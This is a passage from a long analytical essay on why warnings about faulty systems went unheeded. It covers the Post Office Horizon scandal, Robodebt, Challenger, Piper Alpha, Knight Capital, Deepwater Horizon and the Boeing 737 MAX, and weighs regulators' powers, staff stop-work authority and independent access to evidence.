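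Convictions also made Horizon look more reliable. Many defendants, including Hamilton, pleaded guilty to false accounting to avoid a charge of theft, so no court examined the software in their cases. After a jury convicted Seema Misra in 2010, a Post Office lawyer wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would discourage others from blaming Horizon.

About 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted across the United Kingdom between 1999 and 2015, according to *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025). City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that some 236 people went to prison. The Post Office brought roughly 700 of the cases, and other prosecutors brought the rest.

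#### Second Sight and the High Court

Computer Weekly first exposed the problem in May 2009 through the stories of seven subpostmasters, according to its article *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. That year, Alan Bates and others formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. In 2012, under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small forensic accounting firm, to investigate.

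In its interim report of July 2013, Second Sight said it had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems. It also reported that the Post Office had told it about two bugs affecting 76 branches. The larger bug involved only £9,029 in total, too little to explain most of the disputed losses, but it showed that Horizon could produce false figures. The Post Office's public response emphasised the lack of evidence of system-wide problems.

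That same month, the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence in its prosecutions without disclosing bugs he knew about. Clarke considered this a breach of the Post Office's duties as a prosecutor. Convicted subpostmasters did not receive his advice until 2020. Outside lawyers reviewed past cases after Clarke gave his advice, but the Post Office controlled that review as well.

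Second Sight then examined individual complaints for a mediation scheme. It asked for prosecution files and other records, and complained that the Post Office withheld some of them. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed the firm and closed the scheme. Second Sight had reached its own conclusions, but its access to records depended on a contract that the Post Office could end.

Second Sight's evidence only partly favoured the subpostmasters. One of its reports, quoted in the encyclopedia article *British Post Office scandal*, attributed most branch losses to mistakes at the counter. Second Sight added that the Post Office had little reason to improve its systems to prevent such mistakes, because subpostmasters bore the cost. Counting complaints could therefore show that something was wrong, but telling mistakes, thefts and bugs apart required the transaction records.

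A group of 555 subpostmasters obtained many of those records by suing the Post Office. Their lawyers asked for Fujitsu's Known Error Log, which described faults and how to deal with them. The Post Office first questioned whether the log existed, then argued that it was irrelevant and that Fujitsu controlled it. The claimants eventually got the log and thousands of Fujitsu's records of individual faults. A former Fujitsu engineer also testified that staff could alter branch accounts remotely.

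In the High Court of Justice's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in the software could cause shortfalls, and had done so many times, and that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. An appendix, the High Court of Justice's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the bugs and the years in which each occurred. A paper for a Post Office board subcommittee then acknowledged that the Post Office, as a prosecutor, might have to tell convicted subpostmasters about the bugs and the remote access.

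The Post Office had spent more than £100 million fighting the subpostmasters' claims, according to Computer Weekly. It settled for £58 million, and City AM says most of that went on legal fees.

Overturning the convictions one at a time was also slow. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 in April 2021, but by early 2024 the courts had overturned only about 100. Parliament then quashed hundreds more with a single Act in May 2024. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 claimants had received around £1.73 billion in redress, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

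The public inquiry heard 298 witnesses over 226 days and disclosed 274,604 documents to participants (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). Its chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, published a first volume in July 2025 on the victims and their compensation. He wrote that senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

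He left the full account of who knew what to later volumes. *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal, 2026) reported in June that these volumes were on hold until people facing criticism had responded to it. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry still had not published them in mid-November.

### Robodebt

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office had only totals for longer periods, usually a year. The department divided each total evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

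Here is a simplified example with invented benefit rules:

1. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or $26,000 over 13 fortnights, and receives no benefit.
2. She then loses her job and receives $500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing.
3. The department spreads the $26,000 over 26 fortnights and concludes that she earned $1,000 in each.
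4. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above $200 a fortnight. On $1,000, she would lose $400 and receive only $100.
5. The department demands $400 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,200. She owes nothing.

The method works for someone whose pay never changes, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs. The woman could disprove the debt with old payslips if she still had them and understood the letter, but the scheme covered years as far back as 2010-11. The department could have asked employers for the records itself, but automation saved money largely by leaving that work to recipients.

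The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. Officials had reason to expect legal trouble from the start, because internal lawyers advised in 2014 that using averaging in this way would not be lawful. LSJ reports that the Department of Social Services raised the need for new legislation in early 2015. The proposal to Cabinet did not disclose the plan to use averaging.

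#### Rulings that helped one person at a time

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the first of its two levels, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Other members made similar decisions. The department complied in the cases it lost and kept using averaging on everyone else.

First-level rulings were private. The Canberra Times explained that an appeal by the department would have moved the cases to the second level and made them public. The department did not appeal Carney's 2017 decisions, so a person with a new debt had no practical way to learn that someone else had already won the same argument. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that the department had "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

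The department's own staff could also miss the pattern. A manager in the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read a key ruling and that nobody could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Even if that is true, the department could have noticed repeated losses over the same method by sorting the rulings according to why it lost.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, reported on the scheme in April 2017. The report criticised confusing letters and poor support and recommended improvements, but did not conclude that averaging was unlawful. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office about the scheme's legal basis. The Ombudsman could compel agencies to hand over documents but relied mainly on their cooperation. Ministers could then cite the report, which dealt mostly with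 procedure, in the scheme's defence.

#### The court case and the settlements

Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019. The department recalculated it as zero, which removed most of the reason for a ruling. Deanna Amato sued a few months later. Her debt also shrank to almost nothing, but the department had already taken her tax refund, and a dispute over interest on that money helped her case continue.

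In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. In November the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and about a week later it conceded Amato's case. The Federal Court declared her debt invalid. By then the scheme had faced heavy public criticism for almost three years, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

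A class action settled in 2020 for about $1.2 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts, with $112 million in compensation. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the department's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The commission had obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Some of the new evidence supported a further legal claim, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, subject to court approval.

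### What joined the cases up

Therac-25 users found each other most easily. There were only 11 machines, the hospitals employed physicists who could measure radiation, and many of those physicists attended the same annual conference. They formed a user group there in 1986. At a meeting the following March, users, regulators and AECL reviewed all six accidents and agreed on a list of changes in one day. AECL still refused to give users the source code.

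Frank Borger, a University of Chicago physicist in this network, heard about the Tyler accidents and began to investigate why his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever new students used it. The students' unusual typing was triggering the same bug, but the older machine's protective circuits stopped the beam.

Subpostmasters had no conference of technical experts and no way to test Horizon. Their alliance could prove that many people had similar complaints, but showing the cause required court-ordered disclosure. People with Robodebts were better placed because they could use payslips to prove that a debt was wrong. From early 2017, volunteers in the #NotMyDebt campaign collected their stories, and by then the faulty arithmetic was public knowledge. But the department still controlled access to the legal advice and tribunal rulings that showed the whole scheme was unlawful, not just inaccurate for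 some people.

Operators can keep cases from building on one another by settling the strongest ones. AECL settled lawsuits over the first Georgia and second Yakima overdoses out of court. The Post Office accepted guilty pleas to lesser charges, and the Australian government cancelled the debts of people who sued. Each person had good reason to accept, but the next person then had to start over.

Group litigation is harder to end this way because paying one claimant does not satisfy the others. It is also expensive and slow. The subpostmasters needed an outside investor to fund their case, and the judgment on Horizon came 20 years after the system was introduced and four years after the last prosecutions. Such a case can establish what happened and compensate people, but it is a poor way to stop a fault while it is still causing harm.

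### Whether more authority would have helped

Even if the FDA could have halted the Therac-25 immediately after the Hamilton accident, it would still have had to decide when hospitals could use it again. AECL blamed a switch and replaced the faulty design, and the FDA checked those modifications. A stop based on the same diagnosis would probably have ended by September 1985, before the next four overdoses. To do better, the agency needed to know about the patient in Georgia and to have someone independent test the software.

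Canada's regulator asked for changes that did not depend on AECL's diagnosis. In November 1985 it asked AECL to make certain malfunctions shut the machine down completely and to add an independent device to verify the turntable's position. AECL instead let operators resume after a pause three times rather than five, and it did not install the device. The device would probably have prevented the last overdose, and a full shutdown might have spared the first Tyler patient the second burst. Faster enforcement would have helped here even though nobody yet understood the fault.

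After Tyler, the FDA had enough evidence to ask hospitals to stop routine treatment in May 1986. It didn't ask until the following February, after the sixth patient had received an overdose. It hesitated partly because the machine also treated people with cancer and AECL had offered a temporary fix for the one fault then known. But the FDA had doubts about AECL's testing, which gave it reason to suspect other faults.

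In the Horizon case, the bodies with more authority mostly lacked independent evidence or did not use their power to get it. Public prosecutors in Scotland, who had no financial interest in Horizon, also won convictions based on Horizon's figures. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, could demand documents and send cases back to the courts. It began reviewing subpostmasters' cases in 2015 but referred the first large group to the Court of Appeal only in March 2020, after the civil judgment. Stopping the Post Office from prosecuting would have removed a serious conflict of interest, but it would not by itself have put Fujitsu's error log in front of a jury.

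For Robodebt, more authority would have made a bigger difference. The tribunal members had the law and the calculation, and they understood what was wrong. If they could have suspended all similar debts, or if the department had had to either appeal or follow their reasoning, the scheme might have ended in 2017. In its response to the Royal Commission, the Australian Government accepted that existing checks should have stopped the scheme long before the court did.

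A regulator's power to stop a technology therefore works best alongside a right to obtain evidence without the operator's permission. The regulator could then collect complaints directly from users, copy logs before anyone changes them, run its own tests and tell other users what it finds. The US Congress moved partly in this direction in 1990 by requiring hospitals as well as manufacturers to report serious injuries from medical devices. A similar independent check exposed the Wirecard fraud, and one is also needed when AI companies control the records of their own incidents.

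Operators can legitimately object to sharing evidence, since logs may contain private information about patients or customers and source code may be a trade secret. Regulators can limit who sees the material and penalise leaks without letting the operator decide what is relevant. Regulators also need people who can use the material. The FDA reviewed the Therac-25's software extensively but still doubted it could find every fault, so it insisted on hardware that would cut off the beam whatever the software did.

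## Staff who saw the danger and could not halt the work

An operator's staff often have evidence that a regulator lacks, and they work closest to the controls. But an engineer who wants to stop a launch or shut down a platform usually has to persuade a manager first, sometimes within hours, and may lose their job for trying.

### Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle off the ground. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and each joint between segments had two rubber-like O-rings to keep burning gas inside. Engineers first found an O-ring eroded by hot gas after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. In December 1982, NASA began classifying the joint as a part with no backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

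NASA had a way to stop shuttle flights over faulty booster seals. In July 1985, after an inspection showed that a main seal had failed in flight, the Marshall Space Flight Center put a formal constraint on later launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters there, could impose or lift the constraint, and he waived it for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that the managers at the top two levels of launch decision-making had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

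On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote a memo to Bob Lund, the company's vice president of engineering. He warned that the joint could lead to deaths and asked for a team to work on it full time. The Online Ethics Center notes that he copied the memo to Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who shared his concern. The memo stayed inside the contractor, as the Applegate memo about the DC-10 had. Thiokol set up a team, but its engineers grew frustrated with their progress, and the shuttle kept flying.

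#### The night before the launch

The forecast for launch time on the morning of 28 January 1986 was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight a lot of hot gas had blown past the first ring.

Thiokol's engineers in Utah met on the afternoon of the 27th and agreed that the cold was dangerous, and at 5.45 p.m. Florida time they told managers at Marshall. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood that Thiokol wanted a delay and thought Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, should know. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, did not think Thiokol was asking for a delay and decided not to tell Aldrich.

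A longer teleconference began at 8.45 p.m. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber hardens and takes longer to seal a gap, and compared it to pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. NASA asked him to quantify the danger and he could not. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Lund then presented the engineers' recommendation not to launch below 53°F.

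George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under it.

At that point Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation. Instead its managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs, and gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed,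 and nobody spoke. The next day Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers could not prove that, and perfect data might not have helped. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the joints had held in the cold, so a proof that every seal would fail would have been wrong.

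Before the launch, nobody could have offered more than a probability of failure. Investigators later plotted every earlier flight by temperature. All four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. Thiokol had this information, but its charts concentrated on the flights with damage, which hid the pattern. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used the data available before the launch and estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F. That risk was more than enough reason to wait for a warmer day.

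#### Misconduct or rule-following

The Presidential Commission blamed failures of communication and a management structure that let safety problems bypass senior managers. It thought those managers were highly unlikely to have launched if they had known all the facts. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected had he known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. He may be right, but he testified after seven people had died, when it was easy to say he would have objected.

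Diane Vaughan, who developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance from this case, studied the same evening and concluded that Marshall's managers had followed the rules. On her account, they routinely attacked contractors' arguments, and NASA's engineers expected numerical evidence, which Boisjoly's observations of soot did not provide. Mulloy and Reinartz also had no clear duty to report a dispute that the contractor had settled.

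A phone call that night supports her. At about 11.30 p.m. Mulloy told Aldrich that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but he did not mention the argument about the O-rings. He had to report the rough seas because the written launch criteria covered weather in the recovery area. The criteria set no temperature limit for the joints, so no written rule required him to report the possible threat to the crew.

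The rules cannot explain everything, though, because Lovingood worked under them too and still thought that Aldrich should be told. The remedy depends on which account is right. If the managers behaved badly, NASA could replace them, but if they followed the rules, their replacements would probably do the same. NASA would then need a new rule, for example that any contractor's recommendation against launching must go to the top even if the contractor later withdraws it. That rule would help in either case, because it would also make concealment harder.

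Staff who spoke up also suffered for it at work. McDonald, who had argued against launching, told the investigators about the teleconference. Thiokol then took away much of his job. It restored his duties, and made him responsible for redesigning the joint, only after members of Congress objected. Boisjoly, who also testified, was isolated at work and left the company.

### Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea operated by Occidental. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, as did two crewmen of a rescue boat.

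*Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) describes how the explosion on the oil platform probably happened. Two pumps moved condensate, a flammable liquid separated from the gas. Pump A was out of service, and fitters had removed its safety valve and covered the opening with a metal cover that they did not fully tighten. When pump B failed at about 9.45 p.m., the night crew knew that maintenance on pump A had not started, but not that its valve was missing. The valve had a separate permit, kept in another office and filed by trade instead of by location. The crew apparently restarted pump A. As little as 30 kilograms of condensate leaked out and exploded at about 10 p.m.

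Occidental had good reason to distrust its permits after September 1987, when a rigger died in an accident that exposed weaknesses in both the permits and the handover between shifts. The company was prosecuted and fined, but Frank Dobson, an opposition MP, told Parliament that it did not change the arrangements (Hansard, 1990).

The fire pumps were another known problem. Staff switched them from automatic to manual when divers were in the water, so that a sudden start would not suck a diver towards an intake. Divers worked so often that the pumps were on manual most of the time. When the fire came, nobody could reach the pumps to start them, and many of the sprinkler heads had long been blocked with scale anyway. Other platforms switched to manual only when a diver was close to an intake, so Occidental could have protected the divers without leaving everyone else exposed. The Oil & Gas Journal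 (1990) reported that the company had received a recommendation to change the practice.

Stopping production would have made the maintenance safer. Occidental usually shut down the platform for three to six weeks in summer to remove and test its safety valves. A survivor named Rae told a National Academies workshop that the company kept producing in 1988 because demand and revenue were too high. He had not known the valve work was going on around him.

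#### Why the neighbouring platforms kept pumping

Two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent oil to shore through a pipeline that joined Piper Alpha's. An emergency valve on Piper Alpha apparently failed to close tightly, so some of their oil flowed backwards onto the burning platform. The oil burned in a pool under the high-pressure gas pipes.

| Approximate time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10.00 p.m. | First explosion on Piper Alpha |
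| 10.20 p.m. | Gas pipe from Tartan bursts |
| 10.40 p.m. | Tartan begins to shut down oil production |
| 10.50 p.m. | A second gas pipe bursts |
| 11.00 p.m. | Claymore begins to shut down oil production |
| 11.20 p.m. | Gas pipe to Claymore bursts |

Macleod and Richardson attribute the delay to the loss of communications with Piper Alpha. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, a safety specialist's summary, adds that the crews did not feel empowered to stop without instructions from shore. The two explanations are compatible, because losing contact delays a manager who thinks he needs information or permission to stop. A manager who feels free to act can treat silence from a burning platform as a reason to stop.

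The managers of Claymore and Tartan were in charge of safety on their own platforms, but the fire was on another one. If they shut down, their companies would lose production, and the people they might save were on the burning platform. Nobody seems to have told them in advance that a serious fire on one platform meant shutting down the others.

Macleod and Richardson think an immediate stop would probably have made a difference. They also write that Piper Alpha was doomed once the first gas pipe burst, which left about 20 minutes to save it. Shutting down Claymore at 10.30 instead of 11.00 could not have saved Piper Alpha, though it might have slowed the fire while people were still looking for a way off.

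#### What the Cullen Inquiry changed

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted them. The most important required each operator to show in a document, called a safety case, that it had identified the major hazards, could control them and could get people off alive. A new platform could not start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. The operator now bore the burden of proof, as the makers of new drugs already did with the FDA. Responsibility for offshore safety also moved from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace safety regulator.

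Offshore workers had gained elected safety representatives under regulations made in 1989. But the MP Chris Mullin told Parliament that contract workers who asked about safety risked having "not required back" put on their files (Hansard, 1991). John Wakeham, the energy secretary, replied that anyone with evidence of victimisation should send it to him. Such evidence was hard to get, because an employer can get rid of a contract worker by not calling him again, without giving a reason. In 1992 Parliament passed a law protecting offshore safety representatives from victimisation.

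### Knight Capital

The managers of Claymore and Tartan had minutes to act. At Knight Capital, a New Jersey brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares, each minute of delay cost about $10 million on average.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

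In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied it to only seven of the router's eight servers, and Knight did not require anyone to check. When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal that they were complete.

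Knight had warning before trading opened at 9.30 a.m. From 8.01 until the opening, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

Senior staff saw a huge position building up in one of Knight's accounts soon after the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it.

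Knight owned the router and could disconnect it without anyone's permission, but it had no procedure for when to do so, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too. Disconnecting the router before looking for the cause would have avoided this. The same reasoning supports giving a regulator the power to halt work while it investigates.

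In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight mistakenly ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had bought and about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold. The loss of more than $460 million nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Suppose these positions and losses had grown at a steady rate:

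- The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the account passed its $2 million limit in less than a second.
- An automatic stop at $100 million would have cut off the orders after about 40 seconds, at a loss of roughly $7 million.
- An employee who disconnected the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million.

The real losses did not build up so evenly, but the comparison shows why a fast person is a poor substitute for an automatic limit. With an automatic limit, people decide in advance, when they choose the threshold. They also have to accept some false alarms, since a limit low enough to catch an error early will sometimes stop legitimate trading.

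Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake, and it fixed that system without reviewing the others. An SEC rule had required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders since 2011. Knight's own reviews concluded that it complied, and the SEC fined it $12 million only after the 2012 losses.

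### Stop-work authority on the Deepwater Horizon

Many industrial companies now let any worker halt a job that looks unsafe, a policy known as stop-work authority. BP and Transocean both had such a policy on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that Transocean owned and BP had hired. On 20 April 2010 oil and gas rose up the well and exploded, killing 11 workers.

That evening the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping oil and gas out. They lowered the pressure inside the well and watched to see if it rose again, which would suggest a leak. The pressure on the drill pipe rose to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. When the crew discussed the reading, one of them attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up pressed on the fluid below. A second test on a different pipe showed no flow. BP's supervisors and the Transocean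 crew accepted that result and went on replacing the heavy drilling mud, which had been holding back the oil and gas, with lighter seawater.

The national commission appointed by President Obama found that the test had clearly failed, that the bladder explanation was wrong, and that neither the government nor the industry had a standard procedure for carrying out or interpreting the test. Federal investigators in a separate inquiry criticised the crew for continuing after several warnings. But a worker who believes that a test has passed has no reason to stop. Shortly before the explosion, the crew turned off the pumps to look into an odd pressure reading. This in effect stopped work, but they did not close the well, and the gas kept rising.

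The misread test is a better explanation than fear, though fear may have played some part. The inquiries did not show that anyone understood the danger that evening and kept quiet. Consultants had surveyed Transocean's workers a few weeks earlier, and 46% of the crew members surveyed thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. In the same survey, the rig was rated relatively strong on many aspects of safety.

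In 2013 the US offshore regulator made stop-work authority compulsory, which means companies must let workers stop a job that poses an imminent risk, without reprisal. Such a rule could help an engineer like Boisjoly, who believed there was danger. It would have done much less on the Deepwater Horizon, where it would have been more useful to have a written trigger, such as a rule to close the well whenever there was unexplained pressure.

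### How often staff use the power to stop

A written rule about when to stop does not guarantee that people will stop, either. Airlines, for example, tell pilots to abandon a landing and circle round if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable close to the ground. The pilots need nobody's permission, and many airlines promise not to punish them for it. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent research group, reported in 2017 that pilots abandoned only about 3% of unstable approaches. If 35 of every 1,000 approaches are unstable, pilots abandon roughly one of the 35 that the rules tell them to abandon.

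Most of those unstable approaches end in a safe landing, so pilots learn that the limits are stricter than they need to be. Circling round is also risky, and about one in ten reports of the manoeuvre describes a potentially hazardous outcome. The Foundation therefore recommended that airlines revise their limits as well as enforce them. Experienced staff will probably ignore a trigger they think is unreasonable, even when they lose nothing by using it.

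Two experiments in American hospitals suggest that working conditions matter too. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man telephone 22 nurses, pose as a doctor the nurses did not know, and order twice the maximum dose marked on a bottle of an unfamiliar drug. Hospital rules did not allow nurses to take such an order by phone, but 21 of them went to give the drug before an observer stopped them. In 1977 Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug whose effects the nurses knew, the name of a doctor who worked at the hospital, and the chance to talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. Nurses in both experiments had grounds to refuse. The second experiment changed several conditions at once, so it cannot show which mattered most.

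## Regulators that had the power and did not use it

Pilots can abandon a bad landing without anyone's permission, but they usually continue it, and regulators can also fail to use the authority they have. The FAA can ground an airliner in an afternoon. The SEC can demand a broker's records and ask a court to freeze its assets, and the Federal Reserve can order a bank to reduce its risks. The FAA had clear warnings about the Boeing 737 MAX, the SEC about Bernard Madoff and the Federal Reserve about Silicon Valley Bank, yet none of them acted in time. These cases are the strongest evidence against the claim that missing authority explains delay, though they can show only that authority is not enough to ensure timely action, and regulators may still need it.

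### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX entered service in May 2017 with new software called MCAS. If a single sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, which can make an aircraft stall, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because in 2016 the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request to leave it out of their manual.

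#### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

Under delegated oversight, a company's own employees carry out some of the regulator's checks. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the FAA authorises aircraft manufacturers to set up units of qualified employees to inspect and test designs on its behalf and judge whether they meet the rules. The FAA then reviews the employees' work, focusing on what it considers riskiest, and issues the certificate itself.

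The FAA had 1,370 people in its certification service, while 4,646 people in company units held delegated authority. Congress's auditors told the committee's staff that delegates could work on 90% of the kinds of certification activity. According to the auditors, the common estimate that delegates perform more than 90% of the FAA's certification activities is a misreading of this figure.

Delegation saves the FAA from employing an expert on every component, but it can leave the agency knowing less about a design than the manufacturer does. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and called the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed pilots would respond to this kind of fault in four seconds. Boeing noted the test in at least six internal documents. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report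 by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found no evidence that the company had told the FAA about it.

Ending delegation might not have exposed the problem, since the FAA said it had been directly involved in the safety review of MCAS. FAA engineers would still have needed Boeing to tell them about the simulator test.

#### How the FAA calculated the risk

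On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS more than 20 times.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive telling airlines to add a list of symptoms to their manuals and to remind pilots of an existing procedure for a tail that moves on its own. The directive did not mention MCAS. The FAA had removed the name from a draft because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that this left pilots without an adequate understanding of the system. She added that the symptoms of an MCAS failure differed from those the procedure was meant for, which slowed diagnosis. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive.

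The FAA completed a risk analysis on 3 December. In simplified form, the calculation was:

expected fatal crashes = dangerous MCAS failures × share of crews who fail to recover

The FAA projected 15.4 fatal crashes if Boeing never fixed MCAS, assuming that 99 of every 100 crews would respond correctly to a dangerous failure. That implies about 1,540 such failures (15.4 / 0.01), or roughly one for every three of the 4,800 aircraft the FAA expected to fly. The projection covers 30 years according to the committee's 2020 report, but about 45 years according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The FAA estimated that the crashes would kill more than 2,900 people, assuming that each would kill everyone aboard and some people on the ground.

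Few of those crashes would have come soon, because most of the 4,800 aircraft did not exist yet. At the same rate, the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019 would have had three or four dangerous failures a year. The FAA expected Boeing to fix the software by July 2019. The risk before then depends almost entirely on how many crews would fail to recover:

| Share of crews who fail | Fatal crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash from December 2018 to July 2019 |
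|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | About 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 15–21% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 55–70% |

The top row shows how the FAA could treat the same analysis both as proof that MCAS needed a redesign and as support for letting the aircraft fly in the meantime. According to FlightGlobal, Stephen Dickson, who became FAA administrator in 2019, said the analysis had helped the agency decide how quickly Boeing must fix MCAS. Boeing said the FAA's review board had considered the directive and the company's guidance sufficient until the new software was ready.

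The weak point was the figure of 1 in 100. In The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, described how he chose the same figure for a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots, received widely varying estimates and settled on an average. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

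The FAA also had some evidence from real crews. The day before the crash, another crew had similar problems on the same Lion Air aircraft and landed safely, but the next crew did not. If only 1% of crews fail, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts is about 2%. This comparison is rough, because neither crew had seen the directive and the FAA was looking at the fault only because a crew had failed. But it was a reason to test the assumption, for example by simulating an MCAS failure with ordinary airline pilots.

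Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told the committee's staff that he did not know the details of the risk analysis. In February 2019 he and other officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". That month an FAA office concluded in a draft review of MCAS that Boeing had broken no rules, but a system could evidently satisfy the rules and still be dangerous.

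#### The second crash and the grounding

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people aboard. According to the preliminary investigation, the pilots followed the directive's advice by cutting power to the motors that move the tail. But the aircraft was flying so fast that adjusting the tail by hand would have been difficult or nearly impossible. They turned the power back on, and the nose went down again.

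By 12 March regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. That evening the FAA's acting administrator, Dan Elwell, said the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". He added that no other regulator had given the FAA data that would justify action.

The next morning Boeing called Bahrami and showed him data indicating that the two flights had moved in similar ways. Boeing had also learned that a part found at the crash site was in its flaps-up position, and MCAS can operate when the flaps are up. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and told him they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA did so at 3 p.m. on 13 March, citing the new evidence from the site and refined satellite data. The agency needed no new law to ground the fleet, and it had grounded another Boeing aircraft, the 787, in 2013.

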